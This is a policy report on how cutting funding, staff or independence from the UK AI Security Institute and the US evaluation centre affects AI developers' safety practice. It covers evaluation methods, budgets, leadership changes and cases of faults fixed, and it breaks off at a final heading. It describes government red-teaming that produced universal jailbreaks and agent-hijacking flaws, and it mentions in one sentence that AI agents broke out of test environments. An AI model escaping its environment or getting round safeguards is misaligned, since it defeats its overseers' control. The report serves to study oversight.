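# How government withdrawal of funding for AI safety and evaluation bodies affects industry safety practice

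## The public bodies that test AI models, and the argument for their influence

Since 2023, several governments have funded bodies that test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers give these public evaluators access to their models, often before release. The evaluators test whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user could get round the safeguards against such uses. They report their findings to the developer and publish some of them. In Britain and the United States, home of the two best-known evaluators, developers take part by agreement.

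Governments can also withdraw the funding, or maintain it while staff leave and the leadership changes. Whether developers then become less careful depends on whether these bodies made them more careful in the first place, which is hard to establish.

### Two evaluators without legal powers

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute was the permanent successor to a smaller team, the Frontier AI Taskforce (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute; this report uses "UK AISI" for the institute under both names. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute "is not a regulator"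 and will "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, describes the limits of UK AISI's powers. Ministers created UK AISI without legislation, and it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release that it thinks unsafe. If a company declines to hand over a model early, nobody has a duty to tell Parliament or the public. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, UK AISI started with a promise from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, made before the Bletchley summit, to give it access to their latest models before release.

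The American body dates from the same week. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards, to support an executive order that President Biden had just signed. The department's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* describes the order as combining "reporting requirements and voluntary measures", and access to models for testing was voluntary.

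The institute got that access in writing on 29 August 2024, when it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such agreements normally create no legal duty. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

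The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* centred its remit on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "The US centre" means this body under any of its names. The renamings gave it no legal powers. In November 2026 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described the centre's dealings with developers as "voluntary agreements".

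In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that left testing voluntary. Developers may submit a model for evaluation and, if officials judge it capable enough, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with mandatory pre-release testing by the US centre. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes OpenAI's position partly to real concern and partly to business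 interest, since compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies.

### How a public evaluator tests a model

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four techniques. The one that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions that staff put to many models and score automatically. The tested models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions, for instance, rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. These scores are a shallow measure, but they help staff decide what to test more closely. In red-teaming, experts then spend time trying to break the model. When the institute did this with the firm Faculty AI, simple prompting defeated one model's safeguards immediately, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours and did not require much skill.

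Uplift studies ask what a person with bad intentions could do with the model that the same person could not do with a web search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal and let it work by itself. In one that the research group METR ran, the model had to steal a student's login details. It researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, then failed to set up the account from which to send it. (These were the models of 2023. By UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as Rost recounts, models were completing cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience.)

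The institute acknowledged that its testing guarantees little. It could not test every model, so it chose which ones to test by rough signs of danger, such as how much computing power went into training and how widely the model would be available. It would not certify any model as safe, and it called itself "a secondary check". It also keeps its methods confidential, so that nobody can train a model to pass, and publishes only some of its results. The secrecy is sensible, but outsiders trying to judge whether public testing works see only a small part of what the testers told the developer, and even less of what the developer did about it.

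### Safety practice in observable parts

A developer's safety practice is whatever it does to limit harm from its models, including testing, safeguards, outside access, disclosure and limits on release. Nobody can measure all of this at once, but some parts leave evidence.

Access is the easiest sign of influence to track. It includes whether a developer lets outsiders test a model, how long before release, and how much of the system they can see. Agreements record some of this, as do system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Faults that outsiders report and the developer then fixes would be the most direct sign of influence, but they are the hardest to observe, for the reason just given.

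Most of the leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Publishing a framework does not ensure that a developer will keep to it. Rost writes that outside observers saw Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as weakening several commitments. No external body could require the company to justify the change. Developers also choose which test results to disclose in their system cards.

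Finally, a developer can delay or restrict a release. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that was good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Prairie Public reports that the company made the decision itself.

These parts can change independently. A developer could keep granting access for years while ignoring every report it received, or it could refuse access to outsiders while spending more on its own safeguards. So if companies still give access to an evaluator that has shrunk, that alone is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

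### The argument, and what would refute it

Withdrawal here means the loss of public money, or of the staff, leadership or permission to publish that a testing body needs to use the money effectively. The argument that withdrawal is likely to cause harm has three premises.

1. Public evaluators change what developers do.
2. That influence depends on public money.
3. If the money went, nobody else would supply the influence.

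If all three hold, withdrawal leaves developers' safety practice worse than it would otherwise have been. This could be true even if practice improved every year, provided it would have improved faster had the evaluator kept its full funding.

Each premise can also be true to a greater or lesser degree, and the size of the harm depends on the product of those degrees. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a public evaluator is the reason for one in five safety fixes, that it would lose half of its influence if it lost its funding, and that other testers would replace half of what was lost. The loss would then be one safety fix in twenty. Someone can therefore accept a mild form of every premise and still think the harm is small.

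Why would an evaluator without powers influence anyone? There are several possible channels.

- It may find faults that the developer's own testers missed, and the developer may fix them simply because it would rather not ship them.
- It may know things that a company cannot, since, as the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued, tests that bear on national security need "access to very sensitive knowledge".
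- It may publish, as the US centre did with its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists among its news, and a developer that expects a public report has a reason to put things right first.
- It may supply common standards and tools, such as Inspect, the free testing software that the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) announced.
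- It may stand for regulation to come: Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the two companies signed amid a growing push for rules, including a controversial bill in California, and cooperation may have looked like a cheap way to head those off.

The channels differ considerably in cost. Finding faults takes skilled staff and computing time, so a budget cut directly reduces it. The prospect of regulation costs an evaluator almost nothing, but it can disappear without a budget cut if legislators lose interest. Classified knowledge is a more complicated case in the United States, where the US centre leads unclassified evaluations but the June 2026 order gives the classified testing of cyber capabilities to a group of departments that includes the National Security Agency and the Treasury. Some of the work that only a government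 can do would therefore continue even if the centre closed.

All three premises sound plausible enough to be accepted without scrutiny, so it helps to state what would count against each. The premise that public evaluators change what developers do would be false if developers would have acted the same way regardless, for example because their own staff had already found the faults or because the evaluator's report always came too late to affect the release. A friendly press release from both sides doesn't rule out that possibility, but it would be ruled out by a fault that the evaluator reported first and the developer fixed before release.

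The claim that an evaluator's influence depends on public money would fail if an evaluator lost much of its budget and developers still followed its advice. It would also fail if an evaluator kept its budget but lost its influence because the government had stopped backing it. Rost's account of UK AISI gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, since a body that cannot compel companies depends on their wanting to stay on good terms with the government behind it.

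The claim that nobody else would step in would be wrong if private testing organisations, other governments or the developers themselves took over the work, with comparable access and comparable effect on what developers do. Two sources suggest they would not. The British department wrote in 2023 that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most testing took place inside the companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Rost holds that nothing would replace UK AISI if it failed, although its published software would remain in use. But neither the department nor Rost had seen a public evaluator disappear. The department was also making the case for its own new institute when the field was very young, and Rost is a single author who says his cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes.

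### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing AI developers' safety practice before and after a withdrawal of funding is almost useless for measuring its effect, because so much else changes in the same months. Models become more capable and need more testing. Companies grow, hire safety staff, watch their rivals, and respond to scandals and new laws. Any of these could hide the effect of a withdrawal or produce a change that looks like one.

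Developers can also influence government. Anthropic's announcement that it was restricting Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington, and according to Prairie Public, the spread of such powerful models led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the US centre had by then signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. Developers' caution and government testing both increased that spring, so an observer might have credited the government with caution that a developer had shown first.

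A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. It is an event that changes conditions for some firms but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the firms' behavior. In an invented example, ten developers work in each of two similar countries. One country's public evaluator loses its staff because of an unrelated budget dispute, while the other country's evaluator keeps operating. Researchers record the share of serious faults in new models that the firms fix before release.

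| | Year before the cut | Year after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Firms whose evaluator lost its staff | 50% | 60% |
| Firms whose evaluator kept its staff | 45% | 70% |

The affected firms fixed more faults after the cut (top row), but this doesn't show that the cut was harmless or helpful, because firms with a working evaluator improved by 25 percentage points over the same period (bottom row), reflecting the general trend in the industry. Had the affected firms kept pace, they would have reached 75%. They reached 60%, so the cut lowered their figure by an estimated 15 points. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the cut, which nobody can check directly. It also assumes that the cut did not affect the second group.

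The AI industry meets these conditions badly. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US centre from August 2024, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs only in May 2026. Differences between the two groups may not be due to the agreements, because the companies chose whether and when to sign. Those that signed early may have already cared more about testing, or had more to gain from good relations with the government. Google and Microsoft had also promised UK AISI early access in 2023, so they don't show how companies behave without a public evaluator. And five companies are too few for an average to mean much. Industries with hundreds of factories or mines, where one district loses its inspectors and the next keeps them, offer much better comparisons. However, a mine operator facing an inspector with legal powers may not behave like an AI company that has volunteered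 for testing.

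## What withdrawing funding consists of, and what happened to the US centre

A government can badly weaken a testing body without changing its budget. Congress gave the US centre $10 million a year for three successive years. In 2026, the centre lost one director after four days and another after a few months, and it had to stop publishing its assessments.

### Forms of withdrawal

The table separates eight forms. An appropriation is money that a legislature votes for a public body to spend.

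| Form | What happens to the money | What the evaluator loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in appropriations | Falls | Staff and computing time |
| Flat budget while the work grows | Stays level but covers less of the work | Depth of testing, or the number of models tested |
| Dismissals and departures | Falls if the posts stay empty, otherwise stays level | Skill, and the trust of developers' technical staff |
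| Vacant directorship | Stays level | Someone to negotiate with companies and defend the body inside government |
| Narrower mandate | Stays level | Sight of the risks left out |
| Ban on publishing | Stays level | Public pressure on developers |
| Move under political control | Stays level or rises | Independence |
| Closure | Ends | Everything |

Strictly speaking, only a cut or a closure is a loss of funding, but a flat budget is a loss relative to the work if the work grows. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million to test ten models, or $1 million for each. If twenty models need testing the next year, it must either halve the effort per model or leave ten untested. The developers of those ten are in much the same position as if the legislature had halved the budget.

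Staff losses are harder to classify. Governments usually dismiss people to save their salaries, which reduces funding as well as staff. But experts also leave by choice, for better pay or because they dislike the new management, and then the budget can stay the same.

A vacant directorship, a narrower mandate, a publishing ban and a move under political control need not save the government any money. Their effects only partly resemble those of a funding cut, because they close different channels of influence. An evaluator banned from publishing can still report faults to the developer in private. One without a director can keep testing under its existing agreements, though it would probably struggle to negotiate new ones. A body under political control and close to the head of government may even get more money and more attention from government than before, but outsiders have less reason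 to believe its findings.

This matters for the premise that an evaluator's influence depends on public money. If developers became careless after a publishing ban, that would be evidence about publicity, not about budgets. It also affects how long the damage lasts, because a minister can lift a publishing ban quickly, but replacing a team of specialists who have left for industry may take years.

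### A flat budget and a threat of dismissals, 2024 to 2025

The US centre started small and stayed small. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. (The American fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.)

The centre's workload grew. It had testing agreements with two developers in August 2024 and with five by May 2026, so its appropriation fell from $5 million per developer to $2 million. This crude measure understates how far funding fell behind the workload, because it leaves out the foreign models that the centre also evaluates and the growing difficulty of the tests. A system that uses tools on its own takes much more effort to examine than one that answers a list of questions.

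The first open threat to the centre came on 19 February 2025, when Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at NIST, the centre's parent body. Meyer (2025) explains in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the administration was targeting employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year at US agencies. The centre, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, was so new that most of its staff were on probation. Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for".

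It was unclear whether the administration objected to the institute's work. Axios pointed out that the institute's staff may simply have been the easiest people to fire, as new employees were across the federal government. But Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris the week before that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and nobody from the institute was invited to that summit. The institute was also short of leaders, since its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure early that month and the director of NIST had left at the start of the year.

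How many people the institute lost remains unclear. Meyer and Axios both wrote before the expected dismissals, and Axios warned that other agencies had let staff go and then brought them back. Later accounts mention departures without counting them. The institute survived, so the prediction that the dismissals would end it was wrong, though it may still have lost people it needed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer of 2026, describes a small office that was still testing advanced models and was reputed to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

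Without knowing how much capacity the institute lost, researchers also cannot relate the loss to what developers did next. This is a pity, because dismissals of the newest staff, for reasons unrelated to anything AI companies had done, would have had one feature of a natural experiment.

### A new name and a longer list of tasks

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a political reason for renaming the institute in June 2025. He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The renamed centre was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

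The new mandate was probably narrower in subject matter. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which easily include cyber-attacks and biological weapons. In 2025 the wording was a much poorer fit for dangers that people expected from future systems but could not yet demonstrate, such as a model escaping its developer's control. That example would have fitted better a year later, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

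The number of tasks in the centre's mandate seems to have grown, though. The centre was to assess the systems of America's adversaries, including for possible hidden backdoors, and to track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These are reasonable tasks for a government office, but the appropriation stayed at $10 million, so they left less time for testing American developers' models.

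### What Congress protected

For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's funding by $325 million from the year before. According to MeriTalk, the administration complained that NIST had funded the development of curricula advancing "a radical climate agenda", an objection unrelated to testing AI.

Congress refused, and in January 2026 the House passed a compromise by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The accompanying explanatory statement directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million of that to the centre. The $10 million was a ceiling, so that wording did not guarantee the centre the full amount.

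The package also protected staff. Agencies needed congressional approval to cut more than 5% of the employees or funding behind a programme, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*, and had to give 45 days' notice of job cuts, according to Federal Budget IQ. These rules would have made a repeat of February 2025 harder to carry out quietly. But they limit only cuts to funding and staff numbers, so they would hardly restrict the removal of a single director and would not restrict an order to stop publishing.

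The centre did find some extra money in 2026. Transformer reports a loan of $10 million, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving agencies' computer systems. Half of the loan falls in each year:

$10 million appropriation + ($10 million loan ÷ 2) = $15 million for 2026.

On paper that is a rise of 50%, from $10 million to $15 million, but it is safer to treat the extra money as a loan, because the fund normally expects repayment. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* explains that since May 2025 the agency that runs the fund has prioritised full repayment, though it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation projects. These accounts do not include the terms of the centre's loan. If the centre had to repay everything from a flat $10 million appropriation, at $2 million a year for example,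 it would have only $8 million to spend in each of the following five years.

### Two directors and a halt to publishing

In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. That year's events had little to do with money. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. If this is right, the centre lost its director partly because of a dispute with one of the developers whose safety practice is in question, so the event is far from a natural experiment.

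Chris Fall then replaced Burns as the centre's leader. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Fall resigned after a few months and the centre has had no permanent leader since. The head of NIST is also the centre's acting director.

In May, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the newest testing agreements. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI, one of the companies under examination, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November, the Associated Press put specific questions about the centre to the White House, which responded with a general statement about American leadership.

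Security could be a legitimate reason to publish no results. A detailed report on a model's skill at breaking into computers could help attackers, and the executive order of the same month made some cyber testing classified. But UK AISI withholds many of its results and still publishes others, and the administration doesn't seem to have made the security argument in public.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing its evaluations and research much as before. Developers may therefore still have been receiving private reports from the centre throughout the second half of 2026. But the halt took away outsiders' best means of judging the centre's work when they had most reason to wonder about it.

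The administration was not trying to deprive the centre of funding either. In July, a month after the halt, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reports that he said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation able to attract them for "tours of duty". According to Roll Call (2026), the House was already considering a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it.

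### Towards the White House

By October, the centre had its third name. The change followed President Trump's use of "super intelligence" to mean AI. NIST also adopted the phrase more widely, and its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

The change in who directed the centre mattered more. On 12 October, CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, or around April. If they accepted at once, the White House was helping to run the centre when its publications stopped, and Kratsios was asking Congress to fund a body he helped manage.

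The Associated Press gave a looser description on 8 November, citing two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither describes a formal transfer. The centre officially remained part of the Commerce Department.

Alongside the centre, the administration was building a larger body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It had started work by mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, members of the force met the companies that had signed the president's voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration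 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CNA's account of the meeting does not mention the centre.

### The 2027 budget

Congress had not settled the centre's funding for fiscal 2027 when that year began. The figures for NIST are easy to misread because its budget includes earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the totals and the earmarks, and the last column shows the totals minus the earmarks.

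| NIST budget | Total | Earmarks | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, in force | $1,850m | $662m | $1,188m |
| President's request for 2027 | $854m | none | $854m |
| House panel's bill for 2027 | $1,300m | $275m | $1,025m |

The president asked for a 54% cut to the total funding of the institution that houses the centre, or 28% excluding earmarks. The House panel's cut was 30% of the total, or 14% excluding earmarks. Even without the earmarks, these are serious reductions.

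The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bills in November. Its summary of the relevant bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields to support, but has no line for the centre. The centre could therefore keep its $10 million inside a smaller NIST, or have to compete for it with much older NIST laboratories.

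Congress had passed no regular spending bill for 2027 by 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* reports that a temporary law was funding military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. Such laws usually cover most of the government on similar terms. If this one did, the centre entered its fourth year funded at a rate of about $10 million. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that in November a senior senator said Congress still had to agree on its overall spending totals.

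### The case for the changes and the case against

The administration has given separate reasons for separate changes. Lutnick's reason, in 2025, was that the old approach had held innovators back. This describes the centre poorly, since it never had the power to hold anyone back. A stronger version of the argument is that courts, insurers and foreign regulators can come to expect companies to follow voluntary standards, so a company may end up bound by a rule that no legislature passed. Someone who fears this could reasonably want the centre to limit its work to measurable dangers.

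The move towards the White House was meant to improve coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration decides AI policy. This seems to me the administration's strongest point, because testers who are far from a decision can easily have no effect on it. Some people outside government agreed, and told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps funding.

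The critics' argument has changed with events. In February 2025, they were defending the centre's capacity. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the savings from the dismissals would be "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense". He was right about the savings at the centre, since $10 million is about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. His claim about national security was a forecast, and the events of 2025 didn't really test it because the centre kept working.

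By November 2026, the critics worried mainly about the centre's independence. Some told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

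None of them pointed to a finding that anyone had altered, but with no published assessments, it is hard to see how they could have. If the centre answered to the White House and still published, outsiders could check its assessments for political influence, and the coordination argument would be fairly persuasive. But that argument doesn't explain why the centre had to stop publishing, and the lack of published work makes the worry about its independence so hard to settle.

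### Other countries

It is not known whether any other government has cut or closed its testing body. The closest known parallel is in Britain, where the government renamed its institute in February 2025 and, as Meyer notes, said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-driven disinformation. This narrowed the institute's mandate, but its budget is still several times the American centre's.

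*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical safety and evaluation. The assessment measures readiness at a single date, so it can't show a decline. The results suggest that many governments have set up offices faster than they have acquired the ability to test models. Closing an office that had not yet begun testing might change very little for developers.

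## Whether public testing changes what developers do

The evidence that public testing changes what developers do is strongest for the smallest changes. Public evaluators have repeatedly reported faults that developers then fixed, and at least one finding led a developer to redesign a safeguard. But as of December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a public evaluator's result held back a release.

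Much of the detail comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 about their work with the US centre and UK AISI.

### Faults fixed

In July 2025, the US centre began examining ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's staff found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they later built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

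The centre had early access to the product but seems to have found the flaws after release. If so, OpenAI's own pre-release testing had missed them, which is fairly good evidence that the centre added something. It doesn't show how long the flaws would have lasted without the centre, since another researcher might have reported them a week later, or a criminal might have found them first. The case also seems to fall short of the strictest test of influence, which requires a fix before release.

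UK AISI's work with OpenAI comes closer to meeting that test. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models for biological weapons. It would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its usage policies, or retrain its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI doesn't date the individual fixes, but the institute had been attacking prototypes for about two months before ChatGPT Agent's release, so some fixes very probably came before it.

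OpenAI writes that UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. A universal jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards that works across many different forbidden requests. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

The testers had help that no real attacker has. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and the written reasoning of its monitoring system. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This help made the testing much faster, but OpenAI points out that malicious users would have struggled to find some of the faults. A count of fixed faults therefore overstates the harm the fixes prevented.

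### A safeguard redesigned

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers developed a universal jailbreak that the company's standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness that the jailbreak had exposed, rather than only patching that jailbreak, which can leave similar ones working.

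Such a redesign probably improves safety more than a dozen patches would, because it also protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet. And it is stronger evidence that testing influenced the developer, since a company is unlikely to rebuild a safeguard just to please a partner.

Anthropic gave the testers several versions of its classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it released the models. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, and the teams were in daily contact at critical stages. Anthropic says government testers found the weakness that led to the redesign, but doesn't specify whether they were American or British. If UK AISI found it, a weaker US centre might have made no difference.

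### A safeguard that needed government knowledge

Information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty judging alone what its models should refuse to discuss. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA first helped assess Anthropic's models. Then the company, the agency and the department's national laboratories built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic has deployed it on real conversations with Claude.

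Even with that accuracy, most of the conversations the classifier flags could be harmless if worrying ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 nuclear-related conversations are worrying and that the classifier misclassifies 4% of each kind. It would catch 96 of the 100 worrying conversations but also flag 3,996 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The classifier is more useful as one signal among several, and Anthropic uses it as part of a broader system for spotting misuse.

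This is the clearest case of a government giving a developer something it could hardly have obtained elsewhere. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. But the NNSA is a weapons agency with its own budget, and it would keep its knowledge if the US centre closed. The classifier is therefore evidence that governments can improve developers' safeguards, but it gives little reason to think that this particular benefit depends on funding for public evaluators.

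### Releases delayed or changed

Three releases in 2026 come closest to showing that a public evaluator can delay a model.

| Model | Restriction or delay | What prompted it | Known role of a public evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July | Export controls, after a report by Amazon researchers | The US centre tested the old and new safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited to about 20 partners until 9 July | A request from two White House offices | The US centre tested the model during the limited release |
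| Anthropic's latest model in November | Delayed by six weeks | Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards | None confirmed |

The release of GPT-5.6 comes closest to a case of public testing changing what a developer did. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the US government's request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, meaning it was comparable to the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington in April. The US centre tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

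White House offices asked for the limit, and most of the known testing came afterwards. An early result from the centre may have prompted the request, since officials had already previewed what the model could do, but nobody has said so publicly. The testing also didn't visibly delay the general release. News broke on 25 June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and it came exactly two weeks after that news.

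The review may have changed the product, though. Quartz (2026) reports that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman didn't specify the changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI repaired a serious weakness or adjusted some wording. Altman also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (Axios, 2026), but he had reason to be polite because OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

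A finding from outside Anthropic clearly changed both the release of Fable 5 and its safeguards, but the finding came from a private company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Three days after the release, the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

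Anthropic thought the weakness was minor, since its tests showed that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed they were very strong. If the centre's testing affected the timing at all, it probably helped the model return sooner.

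In November, Anthropic made the release of its latest frontier model depend on its own satisfaction with safety and security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as willing to delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Public evaluators' findings may have contributed to the company's judgement.

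OpenAI has also released a model despite worrying test results. Before the release of GPT-5.6, UK AISI tested Sol, the most powerful model in the family, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in and told it to attack. It cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex than the simulation. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards.

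A public evaluator may have held back a release without outsiders learning of it. Developers have little reason to announce embarrassing results from a government test, and evaluators keep many results confidential. A private warning could easily delay a launch by a week, but a delay of several months would be much harder to hide.

### Whether the developers' accounts are reliable

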